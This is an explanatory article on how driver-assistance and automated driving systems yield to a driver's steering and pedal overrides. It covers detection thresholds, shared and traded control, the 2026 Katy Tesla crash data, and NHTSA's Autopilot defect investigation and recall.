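# Measuring whether driver-assistance and automated driving systems respect human control

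## What it means for a car to yield to its driver

Many new cars can steer themselves along a lane and hold a set distance from the vehicle ahead. If the driver turns the wheel or presses a pedal while the system is doing this, the car receives two sets of commands at once. An override is a driver's use of the steering, brake, accelerator or transmission to intervene temporarily in what the system is doing (the UN approval rules define it in much the same way). The system yields if it withdraws its own command, so that the driver's input decides how the car moves. Engineers, crash investigators and regulators measure different parts of this process, and some of the evidence used to judge the car actually describes what the driver did.

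### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The most important boundary here is between Levels 2 and 3. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, anyone using features up to Level 2 is driving, even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. At Level 3 and above, the person is not driving while the feature is on, even if they are in the driver's seat.

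A Level 2 system combines control of speed and following distance with lane centring, continuous steering assistance that keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) requires the driver to supervise constantly and to steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety demands it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) classes Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems, which perform the complete driving task. A Level 3 driver must still be ready to take over on request. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) handles city streets and freeways but remains a Level 2 system, TechSpot reported in August 2026, whereas Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4.

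Responsibility follows roughly the same boundary. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN rule for approving Level 2 systems, the driver stays responsible throughout, and only an automated driving system may permit the driver to stop attending to the road. National law determines who is responsible for a crash at Level 3 or above. A Level 2 driver can correct the car only with the wheel, the pedals and a button or two, so holding the driver responsible for everything the car does makes sense only if those controls can override the system.

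### Ways to override

A system's response depends on which control the driver uses. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compared four Level 2 systems for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. The systems were Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. In all four, pressing the brake causes a disengagement, which means the assistance switches off and the driver has to switch it on again. Pressing the accelerator causes only a suspension, which means the assistance pauses and resumes by itself when the driver lifts off the pedal.

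A driver who presses the accelerator may also take over the speed while lane centring continues. The car is then temporarily a Level 1 vehicle, with steering assistance alone. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the Model 3 manual, Tesla tells drivers to press the accelerator if they want to go faster, and the system stays active when they do. Tesla also warns that the car may then not brake for obstacles, hold its lane in curves or respond to traffic controls. A driver who feels the wheel still turning by itself could easily assume that the car will still brake.

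Manufacturers differ on whether lane centring stays on when the driver steers within the lane. When Mueller and colleagues ran their study in 2023 and 2024, Ford's and Nissan's systems kept it on, while Tesla's and GM's switched it off. GM's system resumed lane centring only after the driver had re-centred the car and the system could detect the lane lines.

A cancel button is the least ambiguous control. On the Model 3, the right scroll button on the steering wheel ends steering and speed control together, and the driver must then steer or brake as needed. The driver can't rely on the turn signal instead, because Tesla warns that it may not cancel a lane change already under way.

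Emergency functions have separate rules. On a Model S, according to Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist*, automatic emergency braking stops if the driver steers sharply, presses and releases the brake, or accelerates hard. A finding about lane centring therefore does not apply to emergency braking, even in the same car.

### How a car detects a driver's steering

A driver's input is fairly easy to detect at a pedal, because usually only a foot presses it, but harder to detect at the steering wheel. In a typical car with electric power steering, a sensor in the column measures steering torque, the twisting force on the wheel, in newton-metres (Nm). Under the simplest rule, the software treats the driver as steering when the torque exceeds a threshold.

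The trouble is that the driver is not the only source of torque. The system's own motor acts on the same column, so that during a takeover the sensor reads a mixture of the two. *Human Intervention Detection on a Steering Actuation System in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) therefore proposes estimating the human share from the dynamics of the steering system. Lee and Litkouhi (2015), in *System and method for enhanced steering override detection during automated lane centering*, a patent, compare what the sensors measure with what they ought to measure if the system were steering alone. For torque, the test amounts to

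|T_measured − T_expected| > T_threshold

and they describe a similar comparison for the steering angle. A related patent application, *System and method for speed adaptive steering override detection*, makes the threshold depend on the car's speed. That is sensible, since a turn of the wheel that hardly matters in a car park moves a car a long way sideways on a motorway.

Potholes, unbalanced wheels and worn suspension also send torque up the steering column. If the threshold is too low, a bump or a resting hand cancels the system. The margin can be narrow in a Tesla, where drivers may have to apply a slight turning force to show they are attentive, but a stronger one cancels the system. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study of Tesla users, one driver described nudging the wheel a little too hard in a bend, and then "you're on a turn with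 no Autopilot anymore".

If the threshold is too high, the driver has to steer against strong resistance from the car. Mueller and colleagues note complaints about this in some systems that stay on while the driver steers. Some manufacturers have responded by making the resistance strong at first but quick to drop as the driver keeps turning the wheel.

With a given signal, a designer who reduces false overrides will miss more real ones. Reducing both errors requires a better signal. Liu, Yamamoto and Bao (2025), in *False positive request detection*, a Toyota patent, look among other things at how fast the angle of a road wheel changes, presumably because a jolt from the road turns the wheel more abruptly than a driver's hand does. Tests of two override strategies for Volvo's lane-keeping aid, reported in *Driver Steering Override for Lane-Keeping Aid Using Computer-Aided Engineering*, showed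 that the choice of strategy also affected how much the aid helped.

### Shared and traded control

Once the car detects the driver's hand, the system can be designed either to stop steering or to keep steering with the driver. The distinction goes back to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) applies it to cars. In shared control, the driver and the system work on the same task at the same time, each sensing the other's force through the wheel. In traded control, only one of them does the task at a time, and control passes between them. A car can do both, for instance by sharing the steering and trading control of speed.

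A common way to write this down, given by Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, is

u_s = λu_h + (1 − λ)u_c

where u_h is the driver's input, u_c the controller's, u_s what the vehicle receives, and λ the driver's share of authority, between 0 and 1. In traded control λ jumps from 0 to 1 when the driver steps in. In shared control it can sit anywhere between. (Readers who go to the literature should check which word means which: Wang and colleagues give Sheridan and Verplank's two definitions the wrong way round.)

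Trading control should leave less doubt about who is steering, while sharing it should keep the driver's hands involved. IIHS's *automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1* favors sharing, on the ground that a system that switches off at every touch discourages drivers from touching the wheel. This complicates measurement, because a traded system that still pushes after an override has failed to do what its designers intended, but a shared system that does the same may be working as intended. One can still require the shared system to push weakly enough for the driver to overcome it easily.

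### Five things to measure

"Does it yield?" breaks down into five narrower questions, each with its own kind of data.

| Part of yielding | What to record |
|---|---|
| Force | Torque at the wheel (Nm), or force at its rim (N), at which the system starts to give way |
| Delay | Time from the driver's input to the fall in the system's command |
| Completeness | How much of the system's own command remains during the override |
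| Persistence | How long the system stays withdrawn, and what brings it back |
| Clarity | Whether the driver can tell which state the system is in |

For example, a driver travelling at 80 km/h with lane centring on might see a pothole 40 metres ahead, in the path of the right-hand wheels, and want to move half a metre to the left. UNECE gives avoiding a pothole as an example of a minor correction that a system may allow. At this speed the car covers 22 metres a second, so the driver has 1.8 seconds to move over. The figures that follow are invented except where a source is named.

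Suppose the lane centring yields when the driver applies 3 Nm of torque to the steering wheel. On a wheel 38 cm across, that takes about 16 newtons at the rim, the weight of a 1.6 kg bag. This is easy with two hands and noticeable with two fingers. The threshold can be much lower in experimental systems. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, set it at 0.2 Nm in their traded-control simulator, or about one newton on a wheel of that size.

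The measured delay depends on when timing starts. If the system's command starts to fall 0.3 seconds after the driver's torque crosses the 3 Nm threshold, the car travels nearly 7 metres in that time. But the driver may have needed another 0.2 seconds to build up to 3 Nm, so timing from the first pressure on the wheel gives a delay of 0.5 seconds and a distance of 11 metres. Two laboratories could therefore test the same car and correctly report different delays.

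How completely the steering system yields decides whether the car moves half a metre. If 1 Nm of the system's torque remains, pulling right towards the lane centre, the driver has to hold the wheel against it. The Delft simulator experiment quantifies this steering conflict, in which driver and system apply torque in opposite directions at the same time. The speed control may not have yielded at all, since the driver hasn't touched a pedal, so a tester needs to record steering and speed separately.

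The system also has to keep yielding while the driver passes the pothole. The driver steers left and then right again, and the torque on the wheel passes through zero in between. A system that resumed as soon as the torque fell below the threshold would take over again mid-manoeuvre, with the pothole still alongside. George and colleagues had their system wait until the torque had stayed low for more than a second and then regain authority gradually. A longer suspension is not always better, though. A short one suits most drivers avoiding a pothole, but someone steering around a fallen cyclist may want the system to stay off until they say otherwise.

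The last measure is whether the driver knows if lane centring is still on after they have steered. In an online survey, Mueller and colleagues showed 1,260 Ford, Nissan, Tesla and GM owners a video of a car moving gently from one side of its lane to the other, and asked how their own system would respond. Most owners in every group answered that it would stay on, which is true of the Ford and Nissan systems but not of the Tesla and GM ones. On the road, a display or a chime might correct the mistake. But even if a Tesla yielded perfectly by the other four measures, an owner with that belief could steer around the pothole, loosen their grip and drift.

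### Yielding, readiness and safety

Whether a system yielded depends on what happened to its command when the driver gave an input. People often confuse this with whether the driver was ready to act and whether yielding was safe, but the answers can differ. If a dozing driver's knee knocks the wheel and the lane centring switches off at once, the system has yielded fully, even though the driver was not ready and the car may crash.

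Much of the research has focused on drivers' readiness to take over. De Winter and colleagues cite a count of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from a Level 3 system, and a survey of 189 studies on the design of takeover warnings. Takeover time measures how quickly a driver responds, but not how the steering wheel behaves once the driver is holding it.

Safety can be a reason not to yield promptly. In earlier experiments, the car handed control back instantly. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*, describe this as an abrupt switch, after which drivers need time to stabilise the car. One proposed remedy is to return control in steps. The design in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) caps the driver's share of control at 30%,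 then 60%, then 90% or 100%, depending on how able the driver seems. This design scores worse on the completeness measure than the baseline it was meant to improve on, which gives the driver full control at once.

Some systems resist the driver by design. In one test in *Shared lateral control with on-line adaptation of the automation degree* (2020), a driver on a straight road steers to change lanes while the monitoring unit reports distraction or tiredness, and the system applies maximum assistance to block the manoeuvre. When the assistance level is reduced to 0.25, the driver changes lanes easily.

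A comparable feature is now in customers' cars. Release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026) describe Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion, which can switch on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) during manual driving if the car detects that the driver is inattentive or may have disengaged the system by accident. Gear Live (2026), relaying another site's account, reported that during the evasion the accelerator has no effect, the brake slows the car further without ending the manoeuvre, and only firm steering against the car ends it. If that account is right, the evasion does not yield to the accelerator at all and yields to the wheel only at a high force. Whether the feature prevents more crashes than it causes is a separate question, which depends largely on how often its detection of inattention is correct.

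## The Katy crash of 2026 and its recorded data

At about 8:03 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 was travelling east on Rose Hollow Lane, a two-lane residential street in Katy, Texas. The speed limit is 30 mph, and the street ends at a junction where through-traffic has to turn right. The car carried straight on at more than 70 mph, left the road, crossed part of a driveway and crashed into a house. A resident died. The driver, who was alone in the car, had minor injuries.

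*Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) is the preliminary report on the crash by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB found that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then "manually overrode" it before the crash by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. The agency released the report on 15 July, warned that the information may change, and did not determine a probable cause.

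The car therefore received an override, and it evidently let the driver set the speed. What the steering did is much harder to establish.

### Three accounts of the crash

According to FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*, which draws on court records, the driver told first responders that he had been making deliveries with the car in Full Self-Driving mode and had passed out before the crash.

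Three days after the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, objected that the software drives slowly through neighbourhoods, according to Electrek's *Tesla admits FSD was on in fatal Texas crash* (2026). Later that day, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, posted that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way, that the car had reached 73 mph, and that the pedal was still down after the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top auto regulator opens special probe*.

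The NTSB's reading of the data supports Tesla's account of the pedal and the driver's claim that he had engaged the system. The data contradict only the suggestion that the software chose the speed, and they can't show whether he was conscious. Medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). These results weaken his account but don't rule out a faint.

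The most detailed account of the crash comes from the criminal case and is the prosecution's version. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, and he had not entered a plea by the middle of the month, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). According to the complaint, as summarized in Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*, the driver pressed the accelerator as the car approached a stop sign, which carried it through the intersection. Seconds later, the system switched on the left turn signal and began steering left, towards his next delivery. He pressed the accelerator again, the steering wheel turned back to the right, and the car sped on towards the end of the street.

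Reports of the complaint differ on how the driver pressed the accelerator. FOX 26 Houston reported that the pedal reached 100% within six seconds, while Electrek reported that he held it down for about six seconds. The difference matters because a driver who mistook the accelerator for the brake would probably press it fully almost at once, whereas a gradual press would look more like a wish to go faster. A rough calculation makes an early, hard press more likely. If the car was travelling at 15 mph when it began the turn (an assumed figure) and reached 73 mph six seconds later, its average acceleration was 4.3 metres per second squared. That is equivalent to 0 to 60 mph in just over six seconds, which leaves little time for a gradual press.

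Even so, an early press fits more than one explanation. Prosecutors point to searches on the driver's phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid", which suggest that he wanted the car to hurry. Electrek thinks it more likely that the car did something he didn't expect and he hit the wrong pedal while trying to correct it. But the complaint describes the car making a planned turn towards his next stop, and nothing in it obviously called for an emergency correction. An unconscious driver's foot could also have pushed the pedal down. The pedal sensor measures only position, and a car that yields to position will yield in all of these cases. (The UN rules leave room for a car to refuse a pedal input that looks like a mistake.)

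### What the car stores and who can read it

A modern car may keep two kinds of crash record. One is the event data recorder, a small memory, usually in the airbag control module, that saves a few signals from the seconds around an impact. US rules have long required such a recorder to save the car's speed, the accelerator or throttle position, and whether the driver was braking, twice a second for the five seconds before the impact. Recording the steering angle is optional.

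A five-second recording window can miss the moment a driver overrides the system. If the driver floors the accelerator six seconds before impact, the recorder captures the pedal already down, but not how the system responded when the driver pressed it.

Manufacturers' own logs cover much more. Investigators in Katy downloaded video and data on acceleration, braking, steering and speed, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Driver Who Blamed FSD For Fatal Home Crash Charged With Manslaughter* (2026). They could rule out any braking in the final minute and trace the driver's use of Full Self-Driving over the preceding hours. After a collision, a Tesla may also upload data from around the impact, called a "collision snapshot", to the company's servers.

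Access to these records is uneven. Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and police generally need consent or a court order to read it. The Katy driver consented. Federal safety investigators have their own authority to obtain the data. The NTSB made the county sheriff's office and Tesla parties to its investigation. The victim's family is suing Tesla and the driver, and its lawyers say they plan to obtain the collision snapshot and analyse it themselves.

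Tesla thus helps to investigate a crash for which it may have to pay, and it holds some of the evidence. Its record on this is poor, at least as Electrek tells it. In a lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, the company told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, until an independent researcher recovered the snapshot that the car had sent to Tesla's servers. (Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, so its commentary deserves some discount, but this is a specific claim about a case that went to trial.)

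The NTSB's agreement with Tesla is therefore useful, but their findings aren't independent because both relied on data from the same car. A faulty pedal sensor would have misled both the NTSB and Tesla, so the physical inspection matters. Carscoops reported that investigators found no mechanical defect, no stuck accelerator and no floor mat in the way. Security camera footage separately recorded the car's path.

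There is also a mechanical reason to trust the pedal reading. Tesla notes in its instructions for *Autosteer*, a related feature, that the accelerator pedal does not move when the car speeds up by itself. If Full Self-Driving works the same way, a reading of 100% means that something pressed the pedal. A log of the steering wheel's angle, however, shows only that the wheel moved right, not whether the driver or the system's motor moved it. To find out, an investigator would need the steering torque and, ideally, the command that the system was sending at the time. Even complete torque readings would measure only the force on a sensor, and someone would still have to work out how much resistance the driver felt.

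### Whether the steering stayed on

Several news reports went further than the NTSB. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) presents the agency as having found that the acceleration "disabled" the system. The headline of Condon's *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (2026) stated that a human had been steering. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* concluded that the finding "clears" Tesla's software in this crash. The NTSB's text supports none of these claims. It doesn't discuss whether steering assistance stayed on and states that all aspects of the crash remain under investigation.

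The word "overrode" probably caused the confusion, because in everyday speech someone who overrides a machine has switched it off. Tesla's instructions list only the brake, the scroll button and manual steering as ways to disengage Full Self-Driving (Supervised), not the accelerator. In the same instructions, Tesla invites drivers to "assist the system" by pressing the accelerator lightly when it hesitates at a stop sign or traffic light.

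Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash*, a post on the law faculty's blog, reaches a similar view from the Key Largo case. That driver also had his foot on the accelerator while Tesla's older Autopilot was engaged. Trial evidence showed that pressing the pedal overrode the cruise control but left the automatic steering on. The post leaves open whether Full Self-Driving (Supervised) behaves the same way, but describes "overridden" as at least somewhat misleading.

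The events at the stop sign are the best evidence of what the accelerator does in the Katy car. If Electrek's summary of the complaint is accurate, the driver used the accelerator there to override the system's speed, and seconds later the system signalled and began to steer left. Pressing the pedal therefore had not switched off the steering, unless he had re-engaged the system in between, which nobody has reported. On this evidence, Engadget's word "disabled" does not accurately describe what the pedal generally does in this car.

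What happened during the left turn is less clear. The driver may have turned the wheel to the right himself. By Tesla's own list, that would have ended the system's control altogether, and the headline about a human steering would be correct. The system may instead have abandoned the turn because the car was going too fast for it, and kept steering down the street. Or the system may have disengaged for some other reason and the wheel straightened by itself, as a car's wheels tend to do when it moves forward. Electrek favors the first explanation, writing that the system steered until the driver cancelled its turn. That is a reasonable inference from the summary, but still an inference, and ABC7 San Francisco's account of the court documents adds that the driver did not try to turn away from the house.

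The outcome would probably have been the same whatever the answer. At 70 mph, with good tyres on a dry road, a car needs a turning radius of about 125 metres, far too wide for a right-angled junction between two residential streets. But the answer determines how useful the crash is as evidence about yielding. There is little public evidence on the five measures introduced earlier, particularly on steering.

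| Part of yielding | Speed control | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Pedal at 100%, far beyond any plausible threshold | No published torque |
| Delay | No published timing | No published timing |
| Completeness | The car reached 73 mph, so the system was not holding it back | Still on after the stop sign, unknown after the left turn began |
| Persistence | Pedal still down after the impact, so the system had no occasion to resume | Unknown |
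| Clarity | The driver said afterwards that the car had been driving itself | The same statement, which did not separate steering from speed |

The entry on clarity has received too little attention. A driver whose foot controls the speed while the wheel turns by itself could sincerely say that the car was driving itself. Police and reporters treated the driver's statement as a false excuse, and it may have been one. Nothing published so far shows what the screen displayed in the last few seconds, or whether the car had sounded the chime that Tesla uses to announce a disengagement.

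### Spring, Texas, in 2021

An earlier Texas crash shows how investigators can fill some of these gaps. On 17 April 2021 a Tesla Model S left a residential road near Spring, hit a tree and caught fire, killing both men in it. Claims Journal's *Automated Steering 'Not Available' on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021) reported that local police believed nobody had been in the driver's seat, and suspicion fell on Autopilot.

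Evidence against that account first came in May, when the NTSB (2021) announced that a home security camera had filmed the owner getting into the driver's seat. The car then travelled only about 550 feet before leaving the road. The fire had destroyed the main data storage device and damaged the module that controls the airbags and seat belts, which the agency's laboratory repaired with help from the module's manufacturer. According to an October update quoted in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Tesla crash texas driver seat occupied ntsb* (2021), both front seats had been occupied, both belts had been buckled, and the driver had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8%. The top speed in the last five seconds was 67 mph, according to Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla.

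Spring and Katy look alike. In both, people first blamed the automation, and the recorded data then showed a foot hard on the accelerator. Recorders are good at correcting this kind of error, because seat occupancy and pedal position are simple signals that change little in the interpretation. (The Spring module also survived a fire that destroyed a richer source of data, which is a good argument for keeping a second record.)

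Investigators had a road test as well as the recorder to help determine whether the car had been steering itself. The NTSB took an identical model to the same road and tried to switch on each part of Autopilot. The cruise control engaged, but the automatic steering would not. The fire could not destroy this evidence, but it is weaker than a log from the crashed car because two cars of the same model may run different software.

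A similar test could help show whether the system or the driver ended the turn in Katy. An engineer could take a Model 3 with the same software to a closed course, let it begin a left turn and press the accelerator to the floor while measuring the torque on the steering wheel. If the car straightened out by itself, the system could have ended the turn in Katy without steering input from the driver. If it kept turning left, it would be more likely that the driver had steered out of the turn. Tesla updates its software often, so it is important to run the test soon or preserve the version that was in the car.

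### Crashes without an override

In some other crashes, even a complete log could not show whether the system yields to the driver, because the driver gave no input. In March 2018 a Tesla Model X with Autopilot engaged steered out of its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. The NTSB found no braking or evasive steering before the impact. Investigators could therefore examine why the car left its lane and why the driver did not react. The data do not show whether the car would have let go immediately or resisted him if he had grabbed the wheel two seconds earlier.

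The Mountain View crash still matters to the wider study of control because the car steered towards a barrier and nobody corrected it, which is a plain example of a gap in control. Calvert and colleagues (2020) used crash analyses to look for such gaps. A single well-documented crash is enough to prove that a gap exists, but crashes are much less useful for estimating how often a system resists its driver.

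### Why crash files exaggerate resistance

As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose drivers override a system 10,000 times and the car resists 10 of those overrides. Suppose also that 20% of the resisted overrides end in a crash, compared with 0.01% of the others.

| | Overrides | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Car resists | 10 | 2 |
| Car yields | 9,990 | 1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3 |

Someone who reads only the crash files will find resistance in two of the three. As a probability,

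P(resisted | crash) = (0.001 × 0.2) / (0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.67

The car resisted in 0.1% of overrides, but it resisted in about 67% of the crashes. Estimating the frequency of resistance from the crash files would therefore overstate it by a factor of more than 600, even if investigators read every log correctly. This is a selection effect, because resistance makes a crash more likely and only crashes produce files.

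To correct for the bias and estimate how often the car resists overrides, an investigator needs the crash rates for resisted and unresisted overrides. Calculating those rates requires counting the overrides that ended safely. If the car resisted only 2 overrides in 10,000 and both ended in a crash, the files would again contain two crashes with resistance and one without, so the investigator couldn't tell that resistance was one-fifth as common.

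In the first example, eight of the ten resisted overrides ended safely. They would be some of the most informative cases, because the driver overcame the system's resistance, but they produce no crash investigation. The car in the fatal Katy crash belongs in the other row, with the overrides that were not resisted, at least for its speed control, which yielded to the pedal before the crash. A crash after an override is therefore not in itself a sign that the car resisted.

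Crash files pass through a second selection because agencies can't investigate every crash in depth. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, also opened a special investigation of the Katy crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer counted 46 such investigations over the past decade into Teslas using self-driving or driver-assistance technology, with at least one death in more than a dozen of them. Crashes that kill people or make the news are presumably more likely to be investigated this way than minor ones. US crash-reporting rules bring in many more cases, but they cover only crashes, so they miss drivers who struggle with the wheel, regain control and avoid a crash.

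## The US investigation of Tesla Autopilot

NHTSA had 956 crashes to examine when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot for defects, whereas the Katy investigators had one. NHTSA's engineers could also drive the cars. Pooling crashes can reveal a pattern that no single case would show, but it doesn't remove the selection effect, because every case is still a crash.

NHTSA opened the investigation in August 2021 over eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer engaged. It upgraded the case in June 2022 to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which covered about two million cars, and closed it on 25 April 2024. Autopilot here means Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, running together with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages its speed and following distance. When the driver overrides Autopilot, one feature can turn off while the other stays on.

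Two of NHTSA's findings about Autopilot yielding control to the driver seem to contradict each other. In vehicle tests, NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer, but in its crash analysis, it found that Autopilot had often given up the steering to drivers who apparently didn't mean to take it.

### Sorting 956 crashes

NHTSA reviewed the crashes in two batches, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). For 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022, analysts studied onboard video, event data recorders and vehicle logs. For another 510, up to August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. The second batch led to similar conclusions, but this offers only limited reassurance because they came mainly from Tesla's own accounts.

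| How NHTSA classed the crash | Detailed batch | Supplemental batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 |
| Loss of grip, for example on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 |
| Driver inadvertently cancelled Autosteer | 55 | 56 | 111 |
| Full Self-Driving beta | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Too little data to judge | 66 | 65 | 131 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 |
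| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 31 | 50 | 81 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 |

In its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA set aside 489 crashes and based its conclusions on the 467 in the top three rows. The numbers add up only if the 489 include the 75 crashes with the beta version of Full Self-Driving, so the conclusions don't cover that system. The Katy car had a later version of it.

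The table has no row for drivers who steered or braked and met resistance. This could be because such crashes are rare or because the evidence would not have shown them. In August 2022, NHTSA asked Tesla for data on each crash, including the driver's steering, accelerator and brake inputs and their timing, the operating mode, and whether the car had detected hands on the wheel (NHTSA, 2022). It did not ask for the torque that the car's own steering motor was applying, so Tesla's answers could not show how hard the car had resisted the driver's steering.

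In most of the frontal crashes, the driver did little that the car could have yielded to. NHTSA could identify the driver's response in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%. Yet in 59 of the 109 crashes with suitable data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds ahead. These figures are strong evidence about drivers' attention, but the useful cases for studying yielding are the 22%, or about 30 incidents, in which the driver steered at least a second before the crash. NHTSA did not publish how the steering responded in those incidents.

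NHTSA also runs special crash investigations, in which a team studies a single crash in depth, as one did for the Katy crash. A defect investigator can do similar work within a pooled study. After a Model Y hit a turning lorry in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, the defects office inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash. Such an inspection can correct a wrong entry in the table, but no agency could do one for all 956 crashes.

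### When a driver cancels the steering without noticing

The investigation's main evidence on yielding comes from the 111 crashes involving inadvertent overrides. In these crashes, the driver appeared to have switched off Autosteer without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. Sometimes the driver's torque on the wheel exceeded the override threshold and the car drifted out of its lane. In other cases, intermittent steering changed the car's heading. The car usually ran off the road without first hitting another vehicle.

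Suppose a driver at 65 mph (29 metres a second) reaches for a phone and pulls the wheel slightly with the other hand. Autosteer cancels, leaving the car pointed one degree away from the direction of the lane, so it moves sideways by about half a metre a second. A car 1.85 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has about 0.9 metres on each side, so it crosses the line in less than two seconds. This fits NHTSA's detailed batch, in which 43 of the 55 cars crashed less than five seconds after the override.

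By the measures introduced earlier, the steering in such a case yields completely. The speed control doesn't yield at all, because the driver has touched neither pedal. A Tesla normally slows noticeably when the cruise control is off and nobody is pressing the accelerator, because its motors recover energy from the wheels. Here the cruise control is still on, so the car keeps its speed and feels much as it did a moment before. The system therefore fails on clarity, because the driver loses a clue that the steering assistance has turned off.

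These crashes were fairly mild. NHTSA recorded no deaths in the 111 crashes and one injury in the 55 it studied in detail, compared with 13 fatal crashes among the 211 frontal ones. The word "inadvertent" needs some care because it describes the driver's state of mind, and a driver who swerved on purpose to miss a deer and then lost control would leave a similar torque record. Video could often distinguish the two cases, and analysts had more of it for the first 55 crashes than for the other 56. NHTSA wrote only that the driver "may have inadvertently or unknowingly deactivated" the steering.

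### Comparison with other makers

NHTSA staff drove Teslas and other makers' Level 2 cars, and asked those makers how much authority their systems had over the car. NHTSA reported that Autopilot, unlike the other systems it tested, "presented resistance when drivers attempted to provide manual steering inputs", and that Autosteer then deactivated. The other systems suspended lane centring while the driver steered and reactivated it without any further action. NHTSA argued that Tesla's design can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, had criticised a Tesla's steering on similar grounds in 2018.

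NHTSA did not name the other makers, say how many cars it drove, or report any forces, so the comparison doesn't show how much more Autopilot resisted than the other systems. NHTSA also did not measure whether the resistance discouraged drivers. The independent findings of Mueller and colleagues are consistent with the comparison for Tesla and GM, but Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on when drivers steered within the lane, so "suspend and resume" doesn't describe every competitor in every manoeuvre.

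A single torque threshold can produce both of NHTSA's findings. A driver who steers on purpose feels the car resist until the torque reaches the threshold, while a driver reaching for a phone can exceed it by accident. Moving the threshold reduces one problem but worsens the other. Under the other makers' approach, lane centring resumes once the driver's hand relaxes, so an accidental pull interrupts assistance only briefly and the car has a chance to correct the drift before it leaves the lane. This addresses the sequence of events in those 111 crashes, though it risks assistance resuming halfway through a manoeuvre.

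Steering resistance was only part of the case against Tesla. NHTSA saw the defect as a mismatch between Autopilot's high control over the car and its weak checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for this reason. A manufacturer could fix that defect by monitoring drivers more closely, without changing how the steering wheel feels.

### The recall

Tesla announced a recall of all 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023. The company wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it did not agree with the agency's analysis and was acting to resolve the case. It described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The risks it listed included drivers failing to recognise that Autosteer has been cancelled.

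NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the remedy, a software update with five parts. Four concern the driver's attention: stricter monitoring just after the driver engages Autopilot, stricter requirements near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways, one-week suspensions for repeated inattention, and larger warnings. The fifth is an option to engage Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. When this option is on, an inadvertent steering override switches off cruise control as well as Autosteer, so the car slows and the driver is more likely to notice.

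This option is a sensible way to address the problem of clarity, but Tesla left it off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on, and could turn it off again, even while driving. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, asked in Fortune (2024) how Tesla could offer a remedy that doesn't get turned on. He also doubted that the changes were based on much analysis.

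On the day it closed EA22-002, the agency opened a recall query to investigate whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In its letter to Tesla the following month, NHTSA classified nine as frontal, six as loss of grip and five as inadvertent overrides. Overrides made up 25% of the crashes after the update, compared with 24% before it (111 of 467). This similarity proves very little, because there were only five override cases after the update and no mileage data.

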